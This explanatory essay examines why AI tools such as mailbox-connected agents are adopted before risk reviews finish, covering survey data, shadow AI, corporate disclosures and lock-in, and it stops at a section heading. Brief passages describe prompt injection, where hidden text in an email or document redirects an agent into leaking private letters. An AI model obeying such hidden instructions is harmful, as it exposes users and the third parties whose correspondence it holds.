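# Why AI tools are adopted faster than their risks are assessed

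## What does it mean for convenience to outpace caution?

People and organisations often start using an artificial intelligence (AI) tool before anyone has finished working out what harm it could do. The benefit is visible on the first day, while finding the risks takes longer, requires information that few people have, and sometimes ends without a firm answer. Adopting a tool before its risks are fully assessed is not always a mistake, and the complaint that AI moves too fast usually combines several different claims.

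Take an office worker with a full inbox who wants help from Claude, the AI model that the company Anthropic develops. The worker picks the mail service from a directory, presses a button to connect it, signs in to the mail account and approves the access on the screen. The instructions that Anthropic gives new users contain little more than that, and the whole thing takes a few minutes. Claude can then search the mailbox, draft replies and send them, according to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*. The employer's security review of the same tool takes weeks. San Diego State University's *Software Request Security Review* gives a typical time of up to four weeks, counted from the day the complete documents arrive. The University of Colorado Boulder may need two to eight weeks for a purchase that it rates as high-impact, according to CU Boulder's *Does the product or service I'm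 about to purchase need an ICT review for security and accessibility?*

The worker sometimes needs someone else's approval. On Anthropic's plans for organisations, an owner has to switch the connector on before members can use it, and an employer whose mail runs on Google Workspace may have to mark Claude as a trusted application. A worker who has a personal plan, and whose employer has not blocked the connection, can connect the mailbox without asking anyone.

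### The basic terms

*Adoption* is a person's or organisation's decision to start using a tool, and also the spread of such decisions. *Deployment* is putting an AI system into real use, either by a developer releasing it or by an organisation installing it. In the mailbox case, Anthropic deployed the tool and the worker adopted it. The employer did neither, but the tool can now access its correspondence.

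An *agent* is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as editing files or sending messages. A chatbot can draft a reply for a worker to send, while an agent can also send it. The usual safeguard is a *permission prompt*, which asks for the user's consent before the agent acts. Anthropic's connectors show one by default before sending an email. The user can choose "Allow once", or "Always allow" to stop the prompts for that tool. Reading prompts carefully does not remove every danger. Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox, but there are some risks involved* describes an attack called prompt injection, in which hidden text in an email or document can redirect the agent that reads it.

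Such an attack would also harm people other than the worker, because an inbox contains their messages too. Economists call a harm or benefit to people other than the one who decides an *externality*. A client whose private letter leaks is harmed by a decision to connect the mailbox that they had no say in. The same client may also get faster answers, which would be a positive externality.

A *risk assessment* is any organised attempt to find out what harm a tool may do, how likely that harm is and who would bear it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that more than 100 experts helped to produce, divides this work into determining how large a risk is and comparing it with some standard of what is acceptable. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) makes a similar distinction for agents. A red team (people who attack a system to find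 its faults) can show that an agent behaves unsafely, but someone still has to decide whether the risk is acceptable and whether the remedies exist.

Testing has no natural end, so anyone measuring the gap between adoption and risk assessment has to choose an end point. A workable one is the moment when a person with authority accepts or refuses the risk of a particular use. That decision can become outdated. The University of Minnesota's *Artificial Intelligence* guidance requires security staff to review again whenever a vendor's use case changes significantly, since an agent that links to new data sources can suddenly reach far more than it could when it was approved.

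Uses keep changing, partly because better models, added connections and users' growing skill each make the others more valuable. This can be called "capability compounding", though that is not an established technical term. A calendar connection, for example, is more useful to someone whose agent already reads their mail and who has learnt what to ask for.

### Four deciders

The user, the employer, the AI developer and the government all influence how soon a tool goes into use. Each benefits from speed in a different way and sees a different part of the risk.

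The user saves time and, knowing what the work needs, can probably judge a draft better than any outside reviewer. Two weeks of good drafts give the user fair evidence about everyday errors but almost none about rare ones. If a serious leak affected one mailbox in a thousand each year, 999 of every thousand users would finish the year without a leak and have reason to feel safe.

Adopting AI tools quickly gives an employer more output and staff who keep up with their peers. Georgia Tech's *AI Tool Approval Standard* (2026), a draft policy, gives competitiveness as a reason to let people start using a tool before its review ends. The employer knows which of its records are sensitive and which laws and contracts cover them, but it depends largely on the vendor for facts about the tool itself. Eric Hull, an IT security manager at the University of California, complains in UC Tech News' *AI Vetting*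 (2026) that vendors often do not want to explain how their products work internally. Persistent review can still uncover risks, as when the university's assessors found significant security and privacy problems in a popular AI transcription tool and advised against it.

Employers can also be unaware of which AI tools their staff use. Virginia Tech's *Use of unauthorized AI meeting assistants* (2026) lists seven products the university had not authorised. The university planned to block them over the following weeks and advised students and staff to delete any existing accounts.

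The developer gains customers, and may lose them to a less cautious rival if it spends extra months on testing. It also knows more about the model than anyone else does. Bengio and colleagues report that developers can see the training data, the safety problems that came up during development and the results of internal tests, most of which outsiders cannot see. But they also report that tests before release predict behaviour in real use poorly, so the developer's knowledge is limited too. *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of people who build agent products, found that they concentrated on reliability and performance and paid less attention to privacy or job losses. They paid attention to a risk when it threatened the agent's performance, user adoption, safety in production or a client's needs. They also lacked reliable ways to check whether their fixes worked. Some fixes limit what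 an agent can do, which often makes it less attractive to buyers.

Governments increasingly see AI as economically and strategically important, so they have their own reasons to hurry. Unlike any single employer, they can require companies to disclose information and can collect accident reports from many firms. Without disclosure and reporting rules, they know less than the companies they oversee. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench a poor rule, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed. It resembles the older Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easy to change only while its effects are still unknown.

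In the mailbox case, the size of the risk depends on how easily hidden text can redirect the model, what the mailbox contains, and how closely the worker reads before clicking "Allow". The developer knows the most about the model, the employer about the data, and the worker about how closely they read. Each of them lacks part of the information needed to judge the risk, and the clients whose letters are in the mailbox have none of it.

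### Three claims that people run together

Someone who objects that convenience has outpaced caution may mean any of the following:

- **(a)** Use begins before assessment ends.
- **(b)** Use begins earlier than the balance of benefit and harm justifies.
- **(c)** The cause is pressure or habit, not informed choice.

Claim (a) is about dates, so dated records can test it. The best evidence would compare the date each tool was first used with the date it was approved. A report on third-party risk management by UT System, which administers the University of Texas institutions, comes close. The reviewers examined 55 requests for risk assessment from January to April 2025 and found that staff had filed four of them, or 7%, on or after the date the contract began. Staff filed another nine within the 14 days before the expected start, which may have left too little time for the assessment. These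 figures cover outside vendors of every kind and omit tools that nobody reported, such as one that a worker quietly connects to a mailbox. Surveys can cover some of these tools by asking workers directly.

In some places assessment does come first, which counts against (a). SUNY Plattsburgh's *Requesting Review of an AI Tool or AI Use Case* forbids staff to connect an AI service to university email while a review is pending. A written ban is weak evidence of what people do, as Virginia Tech's trouble with meeting assistants suggests. A technical block is stronger evidence. Under CU Boulder's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Tool Review and Approval* policy, AI tools and integrations stay disabled across university accounts until they pass review. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), many of the more ambitious agents never get past the experimental phase, because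 risk assessors will not authorise behaviour that they cannot characterise. The usual solution is to restrict the agent's actions until it fits an ordinary assessment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a sharp rise in agent releases during 2025, but also doubts about reliability and security that hold adoption back. So (a) looks most plausible where one person can start using a tool alone, and least plausible where the tool needs someone's approval to run.

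Claim (b) depends on a value judgement as well as on dates, and it can be false where (a) is true. Georgia Tech's draft would make that combination official policy. Under the draft, staff may get permission to use a tool while its review is still under way if the vendor is not on the state's banned list, the data is public or otherwise permitted, the user can stop the vendor from training models on the data, and a person judges the output. Further conditions cover ownership, deletion and security. Everyone who uses this permission starts before the assessment ends, but if they only polish public notices, it is hard to see what they have done wrong. The mailbox agent is different because mailboxes may hold protected records, and Georgia Tech applies separate rules to agents that run with little or no human oversight.

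Some invented numbers illustrate (b). Suppose a review takes six weeks and the tool saves two hours a week, so waiting loses 12 hours. If the tool only handles public notices, and the worst likely error is a wrong date that takes an hour to correct, early use is better even if the error is certain. Now suppose the tool reads the mailbox, the chance of a leak during those six weeks is one in a hundred, and the people affected by a leak would lose 2,000 hours in total. The expected loss is 20 hours. If the review would prevent the leak, the worker should wait. If it would catch only half of such leaks, waiting saves an expected ten hours but loses 12, so early use is again better.

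The evidence for (b) therefore has to cover the benefit people forgo by waiting, how often harm occurs, who bears it, and how much of it a review would have prevented. A single bad incident is weak evidence because it doesn't show how many uses went well. The University of California's transcription case is more useful, though it is only one case. The review changed the advice, and waiting meant giving up little because the university already licensed a vetted product with similar functions. A long run of reviews that approved tools unchanged, or low and reversible harm among early users, would count against (b). The assessment should also include option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known, especially where the harm can't be undone.

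Claim (c) is about causes, and it does not follow from (b). Suppose that 1,900 of the 2,000 hours in the example fall on clients and colleagues. The worker's own expected loss is then one hour, against 12 hours saved. A perfectly informed worker who counts only their own losses will connect the mailbox, which is the wrong decision from everyone else's point of view. The externality is enough to explain this decision without any habit or pressure. Conversely, someone can start using a tool out of habit and the decision can still turn out to be a good one.

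To support (c), a researcher would have to show that people choose differently once they learn the risks, or once a deadline or a rival disappears. If neither changes their choice, it was probably informed, even if it seems unwise. *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype* (2026) offers some evidence of deliberate, informed choice. It reports that, in practitioners' experience, teams increasingly start agents on simple tasks, test them thoroughly and widen their autonomy in stages. But it also reports that many teams expected rapid progress until early deployments exposed instability and gaps in their tools, so some of this caution came from early mistakes.

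A developer can also make an informed choice under pressure. It may fully understand a risk and release the product anyway because a competitor is about to release one. More information would not change that decision. What the same developer does when the competitor agrees to wait would be better evidence of whether pressure drove it.

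## How far does AI use run ahead of risk checks?

About a quarter of American businesses were using AI by the autumn of 2026. Nobody knows how many of them had checked the risks first, because the main official surveys don't record both when a business started using AI and when it checked the risks. Measuring the gap therefore means comparing good figures on use with much weaker evidence about checking.

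### How many firms and workers use AI

Every two weeks, the U.S. Census Bureau asks about 200,000 businesses whether they used AI in any of their functions in the past two weeks. In early May 2026, 19.8% said yes (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites later Bureau figures of 22% for all businesses and, by August, 42% for those with 250 or more employees, up from 33% in January.

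AI use kept growing into the autumn. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's chart of the same data, puts the share of all businesses using AI at 24.6% for the two weeks to October 4. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated 40.7% for the largest firms from the October 22 release. That figure averages six surveys, so it does not mean that use fell after August.

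Later results need more care because the survey's wording changed. An executive order had changed the government's term for AI, so on October 19 the Bureau began asking about "Super Intelligence", with a note that this was formerly called AI. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that 13.9% of businesses then said they were unsure whether they used it. The share had been 10% to 11% in late 2025. Nobody has established that the new name caused the rise, but an earlier change of wording had a large effect. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", which left out marketing, accounting and most office work. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) describes how the measured rate of AI use rose from about 10% to 17% almost at once when the Bureau asked about any business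 function instead.

Other surveys put AI use at between a third and nine-tenths, mostly because they count different things. About 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but the 0.9% with 250 or more employ over half of all workers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) shows how much this affects the results when a survey weights firms by number of employees. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) makes the same comparison using Census data, and finds that weighting raises AI use from 18% to 32%. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) adds two figures that are widely cited in business. One is from the consultancy McKinsey, in whose survey over a third of respondents worked at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. The other is from Ramp, a payments company that can see what its customers buy.

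| What the survey counts | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US businesses that used AI in the past two weeks (Kent Applied) | September–October 2026 | 24.6% |
| The same question, weighted by number of employees (*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*) | November 2025–January 2026 | 32% |
| US workers who use generative AI for their job (Allen) | November 2025 | 41% |
| US businesses in Ramp's data that paid for an AI product that month (Benaich) | September 2026 | 55.9% |
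| US labour force at firms whose executives report AI use (Allen) | November 2025 | 78% |
| McKinsey respondents whose organisation regularly uses AI somewhere (Benaich) | May–June 2026 | nearly 90% |

The Census figure is the right measure of how many businesses have adopted AI, and the worker survey is a better measure of how many people use it in their jobs. The 78% figure is closer to an upper limit on how many people could have access to AI tools at work.

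AI use has risen similarly in the UK. The Next Web's *UK businesses have tripled their AI adoption* reports official data showing that, among businesses with ten or more employees, the share using AI rose from 12% in 2023 to 35% in 2026. Alsop (2026), in *AI trust fails to keep pace with rate of adoption*, reports a much higher figure from an industry survey, which found that 64% of UK organisations were actively using AI.

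Much of this use is light. In Allen's figures for November 2025, only 12% of American workers used generative AI daily, though that share had grown by about a third in a year. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57% of the firms that had adopted AI used it in three or fewer business functions. The nearly 6,000 senior executives surveyed in four countries for *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. A firm that drafts advertisements with a chatbot counts the same in these surveys as one that lets an agent pay invoices, so the number of adopters is a poor measure of how much risk they have taken on.

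### What companies disclose

Outsiders can rarely see a company's risk assessments, so Saeri and colleagues looked at what companies say in public. They took the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value and another 100 drawn at random from the next 900. They gathered 539 documents from these 200 companies, including an annual report from each, and searched them for 24 kinds of AI risk. A language model coded the relevant passages, and people reviewed every classification. A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it described no response.

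Saeri and colleagues estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 companies acknowledged none of the 24 risks, with a 95% interval of 54% to 70%. Among the top 100, the share was 32%. The estimate for the 1,000 depends heavily on the random sample, because each company in it represents nine companies.

The risks that companies did mention were mostly familiar ones. Of the 100 largest companies, 41% acknowledged discrimination, 35% weapons and cyberattacks, 29% fraud and scams, and 26% loss of privacy. A companion study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), asked 272 experts to rate the same 24 risks. The experts put "competitive dynamics", meaning a race to deploy AI at the expense of safety, among the five most severe, but none of the 100 companies acknowledged it. Across all 24 risks, there was no detectable relationship between how severe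 the experts thought a risk was and how many companies mentioned it (the correlation was −0.16, with an interval from −0.54 to 0.28).

Companies were more likely to acknowledge a risk if the experts judged their sector more vulnerable to it. But even in sectors the experts thought extremely vulnerable, companies left the risk out 77% of the time. Companies that develop general-purpose AI disclosed the most, though 85% of them acknowledged discrimination and only 15% acknowledged misalignment, which means AI systems acting against their designers' or users' goals. OpenAI and Anthropic are not in the sample because neither was a listed company.

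Companies that disclose no risk checks may still do them. They may keep their assessments private to protect a competitive advantage or avoid criticism, and in most places no law requires them to publish. The researchers may also have missed documents. They reached 173 companies by email to ask for corrections, and only 16 replied. The study's figures are a clearer sign that a company can act on risks without disclosing them. Of the top 100 companies, 71 reported some measure to reduce AI risk but only 68 acknowledged a specific risk, so at least three described precautions without naming any of the 24 risks.

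Disclosures can also overstate a company's risk checks, since a company can copy a paragraph about bias into its annual report and test nothing. The documents do not show when a tool went into use or when anyone reviewed it, so they cannot be used to determine whether use came first. The finding is still useful to an investor or regulator, who cannot tell from public documents which of these companies manage their AI risks well.

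### What businesses have in place

An official British survey gets closer to what happens inside firms. For the UK government's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026), interviewers questioned 4,450 businesses between October 2025 and January 2026. Of the businesses that used AI, 17% had a policy or guidelines on it: 5% had a written policy and 12% an informal one. (The publication's executive summary wrongly gives 17% as the share with no policy.)

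Among the businesses with a policy, 62% said it covered AI's access to the firm's data and files, which is about one in ten of all AI-using businesses. But 21% of AI-using businesses had built AI tools into their systems, such as office software or customer records. Even if every business with access guidance were in that 21%, about half of the businesses with built-in AI would have no guidance on what AI could access. This is probably the most direct official measure of the gap, and it concerns the same danger as the connected mailbox.

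Very small businesses weigh heavily in those averages, and a sole trader has little need of a written policy. Among large businesses that handle digital data, 82% used AI, and 56% of those users had a written policy. For sole traders, the figures were 40% and 3%. This means about 36% of large businesses and 39% of sole traders used AI without a written policy. The shares are close because large businesses are much more likely to have a policy if they use AI, but also much more likely to use it. A missing policy at a large business also affects far more employees and customers.

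A policy is only indirect evidence that a firm checks its AI tools for risks, because a firm can test a tool carefully without writing a policy, or download a policy and never test anything.

### Use without the employer's approval

Some employers check AI tools for risks, but their staff use unapproved tools anyway. In surveys published since 2024, the share of workers who use unapproved AI (often called shadow AI) ranges from just over a third to more than 80%, though the lowest and highest figures are based on different questions.

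*Oh, Behave!* (2024), by the non-profit National Cybersecurity Alliance and the security-training company CybSafe, found that 38% of employees had shared sensitive work information with an AI tool without their employer's permission. *The State of Shadow AI* (2025), by UpGuard, which sells security monitoring, reported that more than 80% of workers used unapproved AI tools. UpGuard's figure covers a broader range of behaviour and could include someone who once asked a chatbot to reword a harmless paragraph.

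Estimates of unapproved AI use also depend on whether the percentage is of all workers or only of those who use AI. Microsoft and LinkedIn, in *AI at Work Is Here. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2024), reported that 78% of AI users brought their own tools to work. Because 75% of the knowledge workers surveyed used AI, this was about 59% of all respondents, though headlines often gave the figure as 78% of workers. Some employers allow workers to bring their own tools, so the figure does not measure rule-breaking. A 2023 survey of more than 14,000 workers by Salesforce, another software company, found that 28% used generative AI at work and that over half of those did so without formal approval, which is roughly 15% of all workers surveyed.

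All of these companies have something to sell. UpGuard's customers pay it to find hidden risks, and Microsoft and Salesforce sell approved AI tools that an employer might buy to replace unapproved ones. That gives the companies a reason to choose broad questions and to lead with the largest percentage, though it doesn't make their numbers false.

*Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is a better guide. For this study, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues at the University of Melbourne worked with the accounting firm KPMG to survey more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Almost half of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, including by putting company information into public tools. KPMG has a commercial interest because it sells advice on AI, but the sample is large, the researchers are academics, and they asked about conduct that employers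 had prohibited. Respondents may also have hidden rule-breaking, which would make the true share higher. The early 2025 figure of "almost half" deserves more weight than either extreme, though it includes some breaches that didn't involve an unapproved tool, such as pasting the wrong file into an approved one.

For two years, American surveys showed 35% to 40% of workers using AI, while the Census Bureau found it in only 5% to 7% of firms. One explanation was that many workers were using it without their employers' knowledge. The St. Louis Fed attributes most of the gap to the Bureau's narrow question. Allen agrees that secret use is unlikely to be a major cause of the remaining differences, because so many executives now report that their firms use AI. But he adds that it may still be a substantive problem for organisations.

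The term "unapproved" is also clear only where someone gives approvals. If 83% of AI-using British businesses have no policy, many of their workers have no rule to follow or break. Surveys of unapproved use therefore miss a common situation, in which nobody has decided whether workers may use AI.

### The argument that dangerous uses spread slowly

The evidence so far suggests that everyday use of AI runs well ahead of risk checks. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that this pattern is misleading about the uses that matter most, where errors are dangerous. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, which still allows for large effects. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products and spreading those products through the economy. A new model can appear within months,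 but its spread depends on how fast organisations can change their work, which may take decades. They argue that AI spreads even more slowly in dangerous uses, because regulators, managers and professionals demand reliability that it often lacks.

Their case has support in the data. The usage figures show that a firm can adopt AI and barely use it, and nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues saw no effect from AI on productivity or employment at their firm over the previous three years. Their argument also fits the agents that are still in pilot projects because risk assessors will not authorise them.

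One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples fits less well with their theory, which predicts caution in fields like medicine. The health-records company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests, but outside researchers who examined it at a hospital found that it missed two-thirds of cases and raised many false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor use the failure to explain why medicine has to be careful, but hundreds of American hospitals had already installed the tool when those researchers published their results in 2021.

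*AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, argues that people inside cautious institutions do not wait for those institutions to adopt AI, because a professional with a browser can consult a chatbot today. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Primary Care* (Blease and colleagues, 2024) gives this some support. It surveyed about 1,000 British family doctors and found that 20% had used generative AI in clinical practice. Of those users, 28% had asked it to suggest possible diagnoses, or between 5% and 6% of all the doctors. That is a small minority, but the figure dates from early 2024, when few health services had assessed chatbots for suggesting diagnoses.

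*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), later written by members of both camps, says that AI systems should not yet make important decisions or control critical systems. The two camps still disagreed about how soon AI might become capable enough to break the historical pattern of slow diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that formal adoption in dangerous work is often slow, but as their critics rightly point out, people also use AI informally, which surveys of organisations can easily miss.

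### A tool that researchers tested at scale

A Swedish trial of AI in breast screening shows how thorough an assessment can be. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Sweden. In the other, AI software scored each mammogram for risk, and one radiologist read the lower-risk images while two read the highest-risk ones, with the software marking suspicious areas.

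*Interval Cancer, Sensitivity, and Specificity Comparing AI-Supported Mammography Screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports that screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading, with no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial therefore gives good evidence that AI-supported screening is no worse on this measure, and only weak evidence that it is better. Earlier interim results also showed a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading work.

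The trial began enrolling women in 2021, and the full results appeared in January 2026. Much of that time was unavoidable, because researchers could count the cancers missed at screening only after seeing which women later became ill. The result applies to one system in one well-organised programme, where radiologists still read every image. It provides no evidence about a general chatbot that a doctor opens in another window.

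### What separates fast fields from slow ones

Danger alone does not decide how quickly an industry adopts AI, since safety-critical industries are not at the bottom of the U.S. Census Bureau's tables. In May 2026 the Bureau found that 39.7% of businesses in the information sector used AI, compared with 33.9% in finance and insurance and only about 14% in retail, where most errors do little harm. Retail's rate may be low simply because shops have little paperwork for AI to do. In health care and social assistance, the rate was 27.6% in the autumn, slightly above the average for all businesses.

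Differences in how far AI use runs ahead of risk checks are easier to understand task by task. A clinic counts as an adopter whether it uses AI to write appointment reminders or to read scans. Using AI for reminders needs almost nobody's permission, but a tool that reads scans usually has to satisfy a medical-device regulator, a purchasing department and the radiologists who will work with it, and any of them can ask for evidence.

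Checking is also more likely to hold a tool back where failure is easy to see. The UK government's *AI Adoption Research* interviewed 100 businesses in 2025, and most said that worries about trust had not stopped or delayed their use of AI. One of the few exceptions was a transport firm that tried AI cameras on its trucks to detect people and moving objects, found them unreliable, and held off installing more. The firm could test the cameras on the road and see them fail. A business that uses AI to summarise contracts has no such simple test, and may not learn about a missed clause until there is a dispute.

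Who is responsible for harm probably matters too, though these surveys cannot separate its effect from those of the other factors. In British finance, where firms answer to a regulator, 20% of AI-using businesses had a written AI policy, compared with 2% in wholesale and retail. Finance firms also used AI more than the average business, so stricter rules there have not kept use low. Some businesses in the government interviews trusted AI because they believed its makers had already tested it rigorously, or because it came from a big brand. A firm that relies on a vendor's testing may do little of its own, even though the vendor has never seen the firm's data or intended task.

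## How do growing capabilities make waiting more costly?

An organisation that waits for a tool to be checked before using it gives up the tool's benefits in the meantime. Suppose a tool would add 5% to a firm's output and the firm waits six months to adopt it. The firm loses 2.5% of a year's output. If a more capable tool would add 20%, the firm loses 10% over the same six months, four times as much.

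Capability compounding is one reason to expect the second case to become more common. Better models, added connections and users' growing skill reinforce one another, and AI developers use their own tools to build the next models. The evidence is much stronger for some of these steps than for others.

### Better models make more tasks worth delegating

Handing a task to an agent takes time whether or not the agent succeeds, because someone has to write the instructions and check the result. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours by hand, while instructing the agent and checking its work takes one hour. If the agent fails, the researcher still has to do the whole task. The average time saved by delegating is therefore three hours multiplied by the chance of success, minus one hour. Delegating saves time on average only if the chance of success is more than one third.

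OpenAI's agents passed roughly this kind of threshold in 2026. *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the company's estimate that, on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, its agents' success rate without human help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. At those rates, the researcher in the illustration would have lost about 19 minutes per task by delegating in March and gained about 23 minutes in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, the estimated success rate rose from 13% to 35%.

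OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so these figures may overstate how much the agents improved. That matters less to someone deciding whether to delegate, since learning which tasks suit an agent saves time too. Success also varied widely by task: from August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. In November the research group Epoch AI tested six leading models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees, according to its *Our latest work*.

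Data from a much wider group of users show a similar trend. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic estimated what each session's work would have cost on a freelance marketplace, and the average rose by 27%. The estimates are rough, but they rose for almost every kind of work, so a changing mix of tasks cannot explain all of the increase. Over the same period, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%.

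### Connections add uses and combinations to test

An agent that can read a calendar and a mailbox can prepare a briefing for each meeting once it also has access to customer records. The evidence that connecting agents to more systems makes them more valuable is indirect. In Anthropic's data, operating software grew from 14% to 21% of sessions, and writing and data analysis together roughly doubled to 20%. Such work often needs access to several systems, but the figures do not isolate the effect of adding another system.

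The number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of tools. Ten tools form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, since *n* tools form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. A reviewer who tests each of ten tools alone has covered 10 of the 55 single tools and pairs, or 18%. With twenty tools, the reviewer does twice the work but covers only 20 of 210, or just under 10%.

Two tools can be dangerous together even if each works properly alone. For example, hidden instructions in a document can make an agent leak a private letter only if the agent can also send data out.

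These numbers are illustrative, and they overstate the work of review because most pairs of tools are harmless. If five of the twenty tools bring in text from strangers and four others can send or delete things, a reviewer worried about hidden instructions can concentrate on 20 pairs. But some failures occur only when three tools are combined, and twenty tools form 1,140 groups of three. Benefits also grow more slowly than the number of pairs, because many pairs are useless.

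### Users rebuild their work around the tool

Anthropic also had Claude rate how much each user knew about the task. Novices' sessions ended in verified success, with evidence such as a passed test, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users at an intermediate level or above. The agent took about 12 actions per instruction from an expert, compared with five for a novice.

This is weaker evidence for compounding than it first appears. Anthropic measured knowledge of the task, so an accountant who has never programmed can count as an expert when asking for a script to reconcile accounts. The data do not show how much people improve by practising with the agent. The gap between intermediate users and experts was also modest, so someone who knows their field well may face little lasting disadvantage from starting late.

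There is better evidence that users reorganise their work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that the typical researcher at the company made modest use of coding agents in January and used them every day by mid-August. By then, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives a figure of 5.7 per researcher from OpenAI's November report.

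That report also included a survey of 101 people. The median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. The trade was hypothetical, and the respondents work for a company that sells agents, but few people would give that answer about a tool they could easily do without.

### AI helps to build the next tools

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share was in the low single digits before Claude Code's first release in February 2025. More code does not necessarily mean faster progress, so a better test is whether the models improve faster.

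METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic assessing how much AI research and development had accelerated. It found that the company was improving its models on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Rundown AI. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from other laboratories. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

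Progress can also speed up because of a new technique, whether or not AI helped invent it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and linked it to reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer.

Faster releases make reviews go out of date sooner. If a review takes four months and a new version ships every two, the approved version is two releases old on the day of approval. A four-month review of Claude Opus 4.6 that began when Anthropic introduced it on February 5, 2026, would have ended in June. By then Anthropic had also introduced Claude Mythos Preview, on April 7, and Opus 4.7. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog post based on scores read off a graph, estimates that the step to Mythos Preview alone was as large as a gain that had previously taken about six months.

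An employer in this position can keep the approved version and go without the improvement, or use the new version while relying on tests of the old one. If it restarted the review with each release, it would never finish. A new model doesn't usually change the vendor's contract or where the vendor stores email, so those parts of the review are less of a problem. Findings about how the model behaves go out of date fastest.

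### Lock-in

The connections and routines that make a tool more valuable also make it harder to give up. W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) showed how a whole market can get stuck in this way. In its basic model, two kinds of buyer arrive in random order. One kind prefers technology A and the other prefers B, but each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it.

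As an example with invented numbers, suppose buyers choosing between technologies A and B value their favourite at 10 and the other at 8, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. Once A leads by more than 20 adopters, even buyers who prefer B choose A, and the lead can only grow. Chance decides which technology gets that far ahead. If B would have improved more with use, the market has settled on the worse technology, although every buyer made a sensible choice.

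Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) gave the best-known example of how early adoption can lock in a technology. Typists learned the QWERTY keyboard because offices had it, and offices kept buying it because typists already knew the layout. David argued that this kept QWERTY in place after August Dvorak patented a better layout in the 1930s. He cited US Navy experiments in which the gain in efficiency covered the cost of retraining typists within ten days.

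In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed both the example and the conclusion. They found the Navy experiments badly designed and reported evidence that Dvorak had been involved in them. A government test in 1956 found no advantage in retraining typists on his layout. They also argued that a high cost of switching does not show that a market has failed, because switching may cost more than the better product is worth. Where the product is worth the cost, its seller has a reason to help customers switch.

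Liebowitz and Margolis's argument applies to an employer whose review arrives late. Suppose a tool brings benefits worth 6 a year, and a review then finds that it causes expected harm of 8 a year. The employer would refuse the tool if it were choosing afresh. But if removing the tool costs 10 and the employer would otherwise use it for three more years, keeping it loses 6 in total and removing it loses 10. They would be right that keeping the tool is now the cheaper choice. Adopting it before the review was a mistake only if an earlier review could have found the harm at reasonable cost.

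How far AI tools lock people in depends on how they use them. Someone who asks a chatbot to reword paragraphs can move to a rival in minutes, because both accept ordinary English. A company that has built automated processes and dozens of connections around a tool has more to rebuild. The human alternative may also have shrunk. OpenAI reported in September that attendance had fallen at the office hours several teams held for researchers with failing experiments, and that one team had stopped holding them. That would make it harder to go back to working without agents, though not much harder to switch to another company's agent.

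### Lost skill as a cost of leaving

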